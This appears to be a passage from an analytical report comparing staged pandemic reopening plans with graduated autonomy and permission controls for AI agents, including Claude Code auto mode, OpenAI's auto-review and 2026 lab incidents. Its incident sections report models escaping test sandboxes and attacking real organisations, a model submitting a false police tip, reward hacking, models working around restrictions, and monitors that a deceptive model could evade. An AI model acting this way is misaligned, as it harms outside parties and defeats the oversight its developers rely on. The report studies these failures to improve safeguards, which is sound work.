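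Weber and Taneja leave most of the thresholds to whoever uses the design, so the numbers in this example are invented. A company uses windows of 50 outputs. It allows a skill to be promoted if its correction rate is 5% or less and demotes it if the rate is above 20%. It also requires 90% of outputs to score at least 0.8 out of 1.

An agent at L1 needs 8 corrections in its first window of 50 outputs, then 6, 3 and 2 in the next three. Its correction rate in the fourth window is 4%, which is within the 5% limit and lower than the 16% of three windows earlier. In the same window, 46 of the 50 outputs (92%) score at least 0.8. The agent has met every numerical condition, and a manager authorises its move to L2. Some weeks later, its customers start asking about a new product, and people have to correct 11 of 50 outputs. The correction rate is now 22%, so the system returns the skill to L1 without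 waiting for the manager.

The example has two features of a reopening plan, though they are not labeled that way in the design. Because the comparison is with three windows earlier, a skill with no previous record needs at least four windows, or 200 outputs here, before it can advance. This minimum acts as a dwell time. The gap between 5% and 20% serves the same purpose as the separate closing and reopening thresholds in Ferguson and colleagues' model.

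The formula also prevents an agent that never needs corrections from advancing, because a correction rate of 0 cannot fall and so never meets the improvement condition. Yet an agent that has a terrible window easily meets that condition three windows later. A company could fix this by waiving the condition once the correction rate has stayed very low.

A harder problem is that the rate depends on people noticing mistakes. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that its reviewer has stopped reading carefully. They recommend monitoring reviewers' attention and occasionally planting test cases to check it. The problem is worse at L2, where people review only exceptions and the outputs they don't read go uncorrected. The trigger therefore relies more on automatic checks at the same stage that the agent gains the power to act alone.

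The correction rate also counts every correction equally, whether for a clumsy sentence or a leaked medical record, so a company worried about rare, serious harm would need a separate rule for it.

The step from L1 to L2 is by far the largest, because it removes prior approval for the whole skill at once. An intermediate tier, like Austin's orange stage, would make the step smaller. If that tier still required people to approve a random half of the outputs, the company would also keep getting unbiased data on how often the agent is wrong.

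Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of a language model's answers. They gave the model 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and a second model graded its answers on six qualities, such as whether the advice was practical and stayed within safe bounds. After they turned the professional's materials into structured guidance, the average grade rose from 0.717 to 0.957. It fell to 0.930 when the topic changed, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. The second model graded the answers before a person had checked them. No agent earned or lost a tier, so the pilot did not test the promotion rule or show that it prevents harm.

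### Evidence, demotion and the right to decide

*Safe-SDL* (2026) applies similar ideas to self-driving laboratories, where AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out. It defines six levels of autonomy, from a person doing everything to full independence, which it treats as out of reach for now. A laboratory where people watch the AI continuously may let it work alone within strict limits only after a long run without incidents, typically hundreds of successful operations.

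AWS scores an agent on its latest 50 actions, and the agent advances only if its score stays above the promotion threshold throughout that window. A busy agent may complete 50 actions in a few minutes, a much shorter period than California's three weeks. A mistake that nobody discovers for a month would not affect the score in time to stop a promotion, so a company may need to require a minimum number of days as well as actions.

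Zheng and colleagues have reviewers start from the highest level of autonomy that the agent's capability allows and move down until the risk is acceptable. They set no numerical test for promotion. ExxonMobil used this approach for an agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The agent could plan and carry out a repair by itself, but a bad repair could corrupt other systems, so a person approves consequential steps. Another system helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It is only allowed to give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice once the equipment is down a well.

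In both cases the company could grant more autonomy without the agent improving. Better tools for reversing a bad repair would lower the risk, as would a reliable way to check the agent's calculations. Vaccination similarly lowered the risk of reopening in England's roadmap. The two ExxonMobil systems show how reviewers would use the framework, but not whether it reduces accidents.

The designs differ more sharply in how they take autonomy away. Under *Safe-SDL*, a laboratory automatically drops to a lower level after a safety incident or a broken safety limit. It can advance again only after people find the root cause and confirm that they have fixed it. AWS immediately demotes an agent and restores its last known stable version if its safety score falls below the minimum or the system detects a prompt injection, an instruction planted in a web page or file to hijack the agent. Zheng and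 colleagues specify no automatic trigger for demotion.

AWS also requires a higher score for promotion than the one that triggers demotion. The "trusted" tier covers scores from 71 to 90, but an agent needs 76 to enter it and loses it at 71.

*Safe-SDL* includes a case that shows why a company must define carefully what triggers a demotion. A planning system proposed adding a catalyst to a reaction all at once. The safety software blocked the command because a simulation predicted that the temperature would reach 300°C, and the planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. If near misses like this count towards demotion, the laboratory can react before any harm occurs. But if every blocked command lowers the planner's level, an inventive planner with good safety software may never rise above the lowest level.

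The designs differ in who or what can promote and demote an agent. *The Digital Apprentice* requires a person to authorise each promotion but lets software demote agents. In AWS's pattern, an agent's score determines both promotion and demotion, although an operator can stop all of the agent's tool use, usually within seconds. In Zheng and colleagues' framework, a panel of reviewers sets the agent's level. *Safe-SDL* makes safety engineers and compliance officers responsible for the safety limits but does not specify who approves promotions. Letting software demote an agent is easy to defend because a mistaken demotion wastes some time, which is less serious than the loss of a database that can follow a mistaken promotion.

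### How coding agents gained autonomy in 2026

The leading labs' own products grant permissions more loosely than these designs do. Users of OpenAI's Codex can approve an action once, or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, and neither approval requires the agent to have a track record. Administrators can set limits that users cannot override.

Users tend to give an agent more autonomy as they get used to it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study of Claude Code that Anthropic released in February 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step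 to watching and stepping in, which is a sensible way to use a familiar tool. But each user decides how much autonomy to give based on their own impression of the agent, and a user who has never noticed a serious mistake may have been lucky.

Many people also remove the prompts because they are annoying. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run nearly any program it can write.

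Both companies responded by having a second AI model review risky actions in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. In a sample of 10,000 actions at the company, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Previously, the agent would have stopped at each of the other 720 to wait for a person. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals the agent found a safer route by itself, which left 3 interruptions instead of 720.

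OpenAI describes this as changing the reviewer without granting any new permission, because the sandbox's boundaries stay the same. In this report's terms, the agent has the same permissions but much more autonomy. In tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent did more than its user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model deliberately hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

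Anthropic's version sorts actions by risk. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the agent can read, search and make edits inside the project folder, which people can undo, without review. Most other actions, such as running commands and fetching web pages, go to the reviewing model. In a test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, the reviewing model missed 17%. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" wants a tidier code change and has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

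By August, Anthropic had evidence that people reviewing each action were much worse than auto mode at stopping dangerous commands. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

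The testers were in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. The commands were also obviously dangerous, unlike the ambiguous cases that the reviewing model missed in March, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Still, these limitations can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, and other evidence also suggests that people neglect this kind of review. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

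These findings are a problem for any gate based on human approval. If refusing a prompt counted as a correction, Claude Code's correction rate would be 3%, within the 5% limit in the earlier example, yet most testers let a dangerous command through. Approval rates are therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone also measures how many planted mistakes the reviewers catch.

People seem to pay more attention when they are asked bigger questions less often. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections are matters of taste rather than safety. Even so, a company that wants real human oversight should probably save it for a few important decisions.

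Anthropic made auto mode the default in stages. Individual and Team plans had it as the default from August 14, and by late November 2026, recent versions of Claude Code started most interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. Each extension followed months of testing, but Anthropic published no threshold that the tests had to meet, just as the UK government published none for the tests in its reopening roadmap.

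Claude Code automatically pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval if the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the next prompt. Since users approve nearly everything, the pause may last only a few seconds. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers, which is closer to a government reimposing restrictions. In 2026, leading labs withdrew some agents' access after real incidents.

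### Matching the parts

The matches in the table below are an interpretation. One important difference is that software can inspect and block an agent's action before it happens, whereas no government could check each meeting between two people for infection. Stages matter less where such checks work well.

| Part of a reopening plan | Counterpart for agents | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | A set of permissions and approval rules | Well, if someone has put the sets in order |
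| County or region | One skill, one agent or one group of users | Well |
| Gate | Correction rate, score or risk review | Well in the designs, loosely in current products |
| Dwell time | A minimum number of outputs or actions | Partly, because 50 actions may take only minutes |
| Trigger | Too many corrections, a low safety score or repeated blocks | Well, if someone notices the mistakes |
| Re-tightening | Demotion, or a return to human approval | Well, and usually much faster |
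| Gap between closing and reopening thresholds | Separate limits for promotion and demotion | Well |
| Correction for the amount of testing | Planted cases that measure how many mistakes reviewers catch | Partly |
| Watch for new variants | New tests after each change to the agent, and checks for unfamiliar requests | Partly |
| Limit on hospital beds | None in these designs; the nearest thing is how much reviewers can check carefully | No counterpart |
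| Reproduction number | None for independent mistakes | No counterpart |
| Infections falling under lockdown | None; a flaw stays in the agent until someone fixes it | No counterpart |

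## What happened when labs withdrew agents' access in 2026

In several of the 2026 cases, it took months for anyone to notice that an agent had done something wrong, and the company couldn't withdraw its access until then. Anthropic and OpenAI both halted tests or training after learning that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Their decisions are the best available evidence on how restoring restrictions works for agents.

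Most of the cases happened in testing and training, where models often ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. Neither company was widening its customers' permissions in planned steps and then pulling back. Anthropic gave customers' agents more autonomy by making auto mode the default while some of its riskier training was on hold. Those decisions are compatible because customers' agents have filters that the tested models lacked. But they don't show how a lab would react if a widely used product caused the harm.

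### Anthropic's same-day halt

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records for anything similar. The first incidents it found came from cyber evaluations, tests in which a model tries to break into practice systems so that its developer can measure its hacking skills.

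Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. On July 23, the first day of the review, staff found suspicious transcripts and stopped all cyber evaluations before establishing the full facts. They identified three incidents the next day. On July 27 the company notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the contractor whose test environments Claude had been using.

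In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database of several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

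The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before it was detected. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so their complaints could not have served as a trigger. Anthropic had the transcripts the whole time. It acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connection beforehand, monitored the runs live, and reviewed the records more thoroughly.

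Anthropic reported on September 9 that the review had also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it about seven months later, in August, in runs the first search had overlooked, while they were gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and found no other incident as severe.

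An outbreak that officials missed in January would probably have filled hospital beds long before August. An unnoticed break-in has no similar later effect to reveal it, so someone has to look for it. Anthropic checked because OpenAI, a competitor, had disclosed an incident, which was a sensible reason but also partly luck. If OpenAI had not disclosed it, Anthropic might have continued the tests for much longer.

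### Restarting under new conditions

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes how the company restarted its internal cyber evaluations. It had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the correct configuration of the test environment. Before restarting the tests, it added software that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the software detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests into stronger isolation.

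Outside partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards had to accept further conditions:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs begin, the model tries to escape from the environment under close supervision.
- The partner confirms that the challenge has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it.
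- The prompt specifies which systems the model may touch and which actions it may take.
- A monitor follows each run, and if the model goes outside its limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

Someone with access to the systems could check most of these conditions, so they are a better gate than a general promise to be careful, but they lack numerical thresholds. For example, Anthropic said partners should "ideally" test the isolation at length, but it didn't set a minimum number of escape attempts or a minimum share of violations that the monitor had to catch.

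By August 31, less than six weeks after the halt, both internal and external cyber evaluations were running again. Labs use these tests to learn what a model can do before they release it, so a long halt would have been a little like a county closing its virus-testing laboratories along with its restaurants. Anthropic therefore had a reason to restart quickly whether or not the problem was solved.

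Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A training environment contains practice tasks and a way of scoring the model's attempts, and the model learns to do whatever earns a high score. Most of this training had resumed by August 31, but some environments were to stay paused until people had reviewed them, and others until an improved monitor was ready. California's counties had likewise reopened at different times.

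Penalizing a model during training whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to evade the monitor. Anthropic therefore modified the software for these training environments so that they wouldn't encourage this. A virus can also evolve to escape a test, but with a model, the developer's own training could cause the evasion.

Sealing the environment also isn't an option when a test needs the internet. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic planned to work with evaluators to find out whether they could reliably detect and stop such actions in future tests of this kind.

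### An explanation that kept changing

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. By Anthropic's account, Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise.

By August 31, the company was also blaming the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On September 9, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's written reasoning. Investigators had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was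 unambiguous.

In July, Anthropic took some comfort in the fact that the research model had stopped the attack, because it was the newest of the three models. But when investigators reran the model from points in the original transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Newer models acted harmfully less often but still needed containment. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it's hard to know how they would behave on the real internet. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

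So Anthropic restarted its tests before it understood why the models had behaved as they did. This was defensible because a sealed environment prevents a model from harming outsiders, whatever its reasons, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation can fail, as it had with OpenAI's models, so the monitors matter too.

Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents it had studied in depth. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the software behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. New monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning would have led them to treat its targets as simulated. These results are useful, but they may not carry over to different incidents, because the company designed its new protections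 with these ones in mind.

### The spring freeze

Anthropic had already tried a more formal kind of re-tightening in February, when it undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model finds ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly. Anthropic returned to a version saved before the model learned the behaviour and changed the environments to keep the model from learning it again.

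By spring, Anthropic's staff were producing training environments faster than the company's systems could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally scored the model's written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because it may teach a model to hide what it is really doing. In April, Anthropic began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments it used in production. Their owners tested and fixed them during the freeze, and each repaired environment had to be re-certified before it could be used in training again.

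Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs. This requirement was supposed to apply even after the month ended, so the freeze had a clearer condition for reinstatement than most of the later withdrawals. However, the company was withdrawing training tasks, which only indirectly restricts what an agent may do.

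Reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Like Claude Code's approval prompts, the reviews depended on human attention.

Anthropic suspects that the freeze and its other quality checks prevented worse incidents. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating or were open to it. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack internal and outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. This is good evidence that bad environments can produce such behaviour, but it can't show how many incidents the freeze prevented. The company acknowledges that flaws it failed to remove may have contributed to the incidents that did happen.

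During the same spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not list the criteria. The effort overlooked evaluations, particularly those that outside partners ran, where the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had happened.

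### A false tip to the police

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026), the model had been asked in a test to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It reached a public website about unsolved killings and filled in a form as someone who might have information. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police centre that checks such submissions.

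Anthropic did not discover the tip until September 28, 72 days later. It shut down the automated testing process responsible and added a check for future tests, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on October 7, and disclosed the wider problem on October 9. The department called the delay "unacceptable" and said its own safeguards had limited the damage but did not make a fabricated tip any less serious.

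The false tip was one of several cases that Anthropic found. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds of behaviour: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a fee or access requirement, and using shortened links to avoid limits on a web tool. Some cases involved government websites. Anthropic considered them much less severe than the summer's break-ins, with minimal effects outside the company.

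Yet the October restriction was broader. In July, Anthropic had halted cyber evaluations, whereas in October it turned off live internet access for Claude in all internal testing. That makes sense if the company was responding to what the cases revealed about its monitoring as well as to the harm they caused. The protections it described in August concentrated on cyber tests and risky training, and they missed an ordinary web-browsing test. The search of 481 million transcripts had not led to the tip's discovery either, perhaps because it was aimed at something more serious.

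Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed most of the behaviours to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, and that the company was changing Claude's training in response. This explanation fits the police tip less well, because the test had told Claude to invent tasks on random websites and perform them. Those instructions were risky even for a model that never worked around a restriction.

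Anthropic said it would restore internet access once it had confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It gave no date or detection rate and named no outside judge. Two news searches found no announcement that the company had restored access, though it could have done so without one.

### OpenAI's delayed halt

OpenAI noticed trouble much earlier than Anthropic did but was slower to stop. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) reports that an internal team saw warning signs about a month before a security tool raised an alert on June 27. On-call staff traced the activity to AI agents and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. Agents later got past their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, where they copied four private code repositories.

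Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on July 21. On July 19, agents in OpenAI's tests also gained access to some of the company's internal systems. OpenAI may not yet have known that its models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but the June alert had come more than three weeks earlier.

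The June decision is the clearest failure to re-tighten access in any of these cases. The detection system had worked, and the people who received the alert could have acted on it. They seem to have relied on their own judgement without a preset rule, whereas the American governors who reopened too early had written criteria but did not follow them. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The alert looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time, since security teams see many alerts that turn out to be harmless. Still, a rule requiring the test to be paused while someone investigated would have caused little disruption compared with the harm from letting it continue.

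The date of the halt is a little unclear. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first pause in model development to July, after the incident became public. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI also delayed the release of a model called Astra.

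On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several more incidents from the summer in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, agents found access keys for Department of Education data, although they gathered only public information. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. As with Anthropic's October restriction, less harmful incidents led to a sweeping response, probably because a much worse one had come first.

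OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. It was unusually frank in treating further pauses as a normal part of development. The pause did not keep Astra off the market for long, since outside researchers were using a version called GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

OpenAI's explanation changed much as Anthropic's did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Its investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods. Better isolation would not correct behavior that training rewarded. OpenAI's agents also influenced one another,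 while in each of Anthropic's four break-ins the Claude instances worked alone.

Outsiders mostly complained about secrecy. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that two days after the disclosure, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions at a press event because the investigation was continuing. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on August 26, the same day as a separate METR investigation. By then, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI.

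### Who could stop the agents, and who decided when they could return

| Case | Time before discovery or action | What the company withdrew | Stated condition for return | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training environments, April | Problems had built up by spring | Changes to environments, and the use of flawed ones | Repair and re-certification | Changes resumed after about a month |
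| Anthropic's break-ins | About three months for the earliest July finding; about seven for the January incident | Cyber evaluations and riskier training | Better isolation, checks and monitoring | Evaluations resumed by August 31; some training stayed paused |
| Anthropic's false police tip | 72 days | Internet access in all internal testing | Proof to itself that its monitoring works reliably | No announced restoration |
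| OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face | Over three weeks from the June alert to public disclosure | Some training and the release of Astra | An overhaul of research and training systems | A second pause in September |
| OpenAI's agents on federal websites | Weeks or months | Training of the latest models | Confidence in additional safeguards | Outside use of Astra by November |

In every case, the company that ran the agents also decided whether to stop them. California could order a county back to a stricter tier, but no outside body had similar power over these tests. The people affected could not easily have demanded a halt either, because several learned of the incidents only when Anthropic told them. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so federal officials were unlikely to require such halts soon.

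Anthropic's new monitors partly fill this gap by automatically ending dangerous runs. Halting a whole testing programme is a much bigger decision, and it still depends on managers who also want to finish the model. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that both companies had slowed or paused some work, "but neither is stopping".

Both companies also allowed work to resume without a complete explanation of what had gone wrong. *Safe-SDL* would require self-driving laboratories to find and fix the root cause before regaining autonomy. That standard is hard to meet for language models, whose behaviour rarely has one identifiable cause, and it could keep useful tests suspended indefinitely. Anthropic instead resumed cyber evaluations with less access than they had previously been given by accident. A company could do the same with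 a customer's agent if the agent can work offline, but an agent that books travel or answers email would be useless without its connection.

The stated conditions for restoring access varied widely. Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators were specific enough for someone else to check, while OpenAI's September condition and Anthropic's October condition depended on each company's confidence in its own safeguards. METR, which also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, agreed to investigate the four break-ins for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic restarted its cyber evaluations before announcing this agreement.

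## What changes when one harm does not cause the next

Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police went undiscovered for 72 days. Infections that double every five days would grow about 20,000-fold in that time, but the tip did not cause further tips. The delay still mattered, because the testing process that produced the tip could have caused something worse in the meantime. How much harm a delay does, and what a company should do once it notices the problem, depend on how harm accumulates.

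### Three ways for harm to add up

When infections double every d days, a delay of t days raises the daily number of new infections by a factor of 2^(t/d), so each extra day of delay adds more infections than the one before.

A mistaken refund works differently. Suppose an agent handles customers' complaints and occasionally refunds someone who isn't owed anything. If it does n tasks a day, and each has a probability p of causing an incident, then

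expected incidents per day = n × p

expected incidents over t days = n × p × t

"Expected" means the average over many such periods, so the actual number will vary by chance. Earlier refunds do not affect later ones, so they do not appear in the formula, and doubling the delay doubles the expected number of refunds.

Security flaws in code follow a third pattern, in which harm builds up unseen without multiplying. A flaw usually does nothing on the day an agent writes it. It stays in the software until a programmer repairs it or an attacker finds it. If the agent adds f flaws a day and nobody repairs any, there are f × t of them after t days. If attackers exploit each flaw with a small probability x per day, then

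expected attacks on day t = x × f × t

expected attacks up to day t = ½ × x × f × t²

In this case, doubling the delay quadruples the total harm. Harm grows faster with delay than it did with the refunds, but much more slowly than in an epidemic, because existing flaws don't create new ones. The daily harm grows only because the agent keeps adding flaws and nobody is fixing the earlier ones.

Harms that start out independent can begin to cause one another. For example, a wrong refund can teach a fraudster which story works, and he may then use it again or tell his friends.

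### What three weeks of delay costs

Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a day and causes one serious incident per 100,000 tasks, or an expected 0.1 incidents a day. If the company takes 21 days to notice the problem and withdraw the permission, the agent causes an expected 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 incidents in that time.

In the epidemic example, daily infections grew 18-fold during the same delay. The table applies that growth, and the slower decline after officials tighten the rules, to a hypothetical kind of incident that also starts at 0.1 a day.

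| | Incidents that multiply | Independent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Daily rate at the start | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Daily rate after 21 days | about 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Total during the delay | about 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Further incidents after the response | about 25, over 42 days | 0 |

The multiplying incidents cause about 18 times as much total harm as the independent ones, and two thirds of that harm comes after the response. The independent incidents cause no harm after the response, assuming the company can switch the permission off everywhere at once and each incident does all its damage immediately.

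A company also has to multiply the expected number of incidents by how bad each one is, because even a few incidents can do a lot of harm. Two leaks of a hospital's records, for example, could affect thousands of people, while two wrong refunds are a nuisance.

### Growing use looks like an epidemic

Now suppose use of the agent doubles every 30 days while the risk of each task stays the same. By day 21 the agent is doing about 16,200 tasks a day, and 2.7 incidents occur during the delay instead of 2.1. By day 90 it does 80,000 tasks and causes 0.8 incidents each day, eight times as many as at the start. A chart of daily incidents would curve upwards like the beginning of an outbreak, and a manager who saw only the chart might conclude that the agent was getting worse.

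The incident rate would still be one per 100,000 tasks, but growing use makes a long detection lag more harmful. Over 100 days, the agent would be expected to cause 10 incidents at constant use and about 39 if use kept doubling.

The company should therefore track the number of incidents as well as the incident rate. If the number is too high, the company can limit tasks per day, and incidents stop rising as soon as the limit takes effect.

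### Narrower restrictions and a different test for lifting them

Lockdowns had to be broad because the virus could spread through almost any kind of contact. They had to last for weeks because infected people took time to recover. A company whose agent makes independent mistakes has neither problem. It can take away the agent's permission to issue refunds and let it keep answering questions, or require approval only for refunds above $100. If the mistakes began with a new model version, the company can go back to the old version and leave every permission in place.

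A narrow restriction only works if the company has found the right cause. Suppose it blames the refund tool, but the agent is misreading account numbers. Disabling the tool stops the wrong refunds, but the agent then starts sending private letters to the wrong addresses. When the cause is unclear, it makes sense to restrict the agent broadly for a few hours or days and then narrow the restriction as the investigation goes on.

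Lifting the restriction needs more care than it does in an epidemic. During a lockdown, waiting itself helps, because fewer people are infectious when the country reopens. An agent that has lost permission to issue refunds is just as error-prone six weeks later, unless someone has fixed it. It can't issue wrong refunds while it lacks the permission, so a rule that restored access after a month without wrong refunds would always restore it.

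So the company should decide whether to restore the agent's permissions based on evidence that the repair worked. It could test the agent on the cases it got wrong and on new ones like them, or let it propose refunds for a person to approve or reject.

### Damage that stays after the permission has gone

Withdrawing a permission stops an agent from doing new damage but does not repair the damage it has already done, which can be most of the problem when that damage consists of hidden flaws.

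Suppose a coding agent writes 10 security flaws a day, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of letting an attacker in. After 90 days there are 900 flaws and attackers have succeeded about four times. The company finds out and has four choices for the next 90 days:

- If it does nothing, it can expect about 12 more attacks.
- If it withdraws the agent's access but leaves the old code alone, it can expect about 8.
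- If it leaves the agent working but repairs 5% of the remaining flaws each day, it can expect about 3.
- If it does both, it can expect fewer than 2.

With these invented numbers, the clean-up prevents more harm than the withdrawal. The calculation also assumes that attackers find flaws one at a time. An attacker who noticed a mistake the agent makes repeatedly could search for it everywhere and exploit hundreds of copies in a day, so a quiet first month would not be very reassuring.

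A clean-up needs its own plan and staff. The staff have to list everything the agent touched since the problem began, which may be long before anyone discovered it. They can do this only if the company recorded which agent, running which model, made each change. They then have to reverse or repair the damage and warn anyone else it affects. When Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations in July, Claude Opus 4.7 had already obtained credentials from a real company, and the halt could not undo that.

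*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes estimating such damage before it happens and keeping a running total. For each action, trusted software beneath the agent records the loss expected to remain after any recovery. If a company usually gets back three quarters of a mistaken $200 payment, for example, the software might record $50. It adds up these amounts for each agent, workflow and customer organisation, and refuses the next action or refers it to a person if the total would exceed the budget.

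The shared total catches simultaneous losses that separate limits miss. In the paper's example, fifty purchasing agents, each with its own spending cap, see the same jump in a supplier's price and all decide to buy at once. Their losses arrive together even though no purchase causes another. The paper's feasibility study found that pricing this kind of dependence was the main unsolved requirement. Hidden flaws are even harder to price, because nobody can charge an agent for an unnoticed flaw.

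### Whether a company can afford to wait

Delay does much less harm when one mistake doesn't lead to others. A company might therefore argue that it rarely needs to withdraw an agent's access and can repair the agent while it works, and it would be partly right.

There is still the ordinary reason to stop an agent, that it may be doing more harm than good. Suppose an agent saves $2 of staff time per task and each serious incident costs $50,000. At one incident per 100,000 tasks, the expected harm is 50 cents a task, so the agent is worth using. Then several incidents happen close together, and an investigation puts the real rate at one per 20,000, which raises the expected harm to $2.50 a task. At 10,000 tasks a day, the company loses an average of $5,000 a day, or $105,000 if it waits 21 days to stop the agent.

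The number of tasks affects how quickly the gains or losses add up, but not whether the agent is worth using. An epidemic may slow down as people become immune, but a flawed agent keeps making mistakes at the same rate for as long as it is in use.

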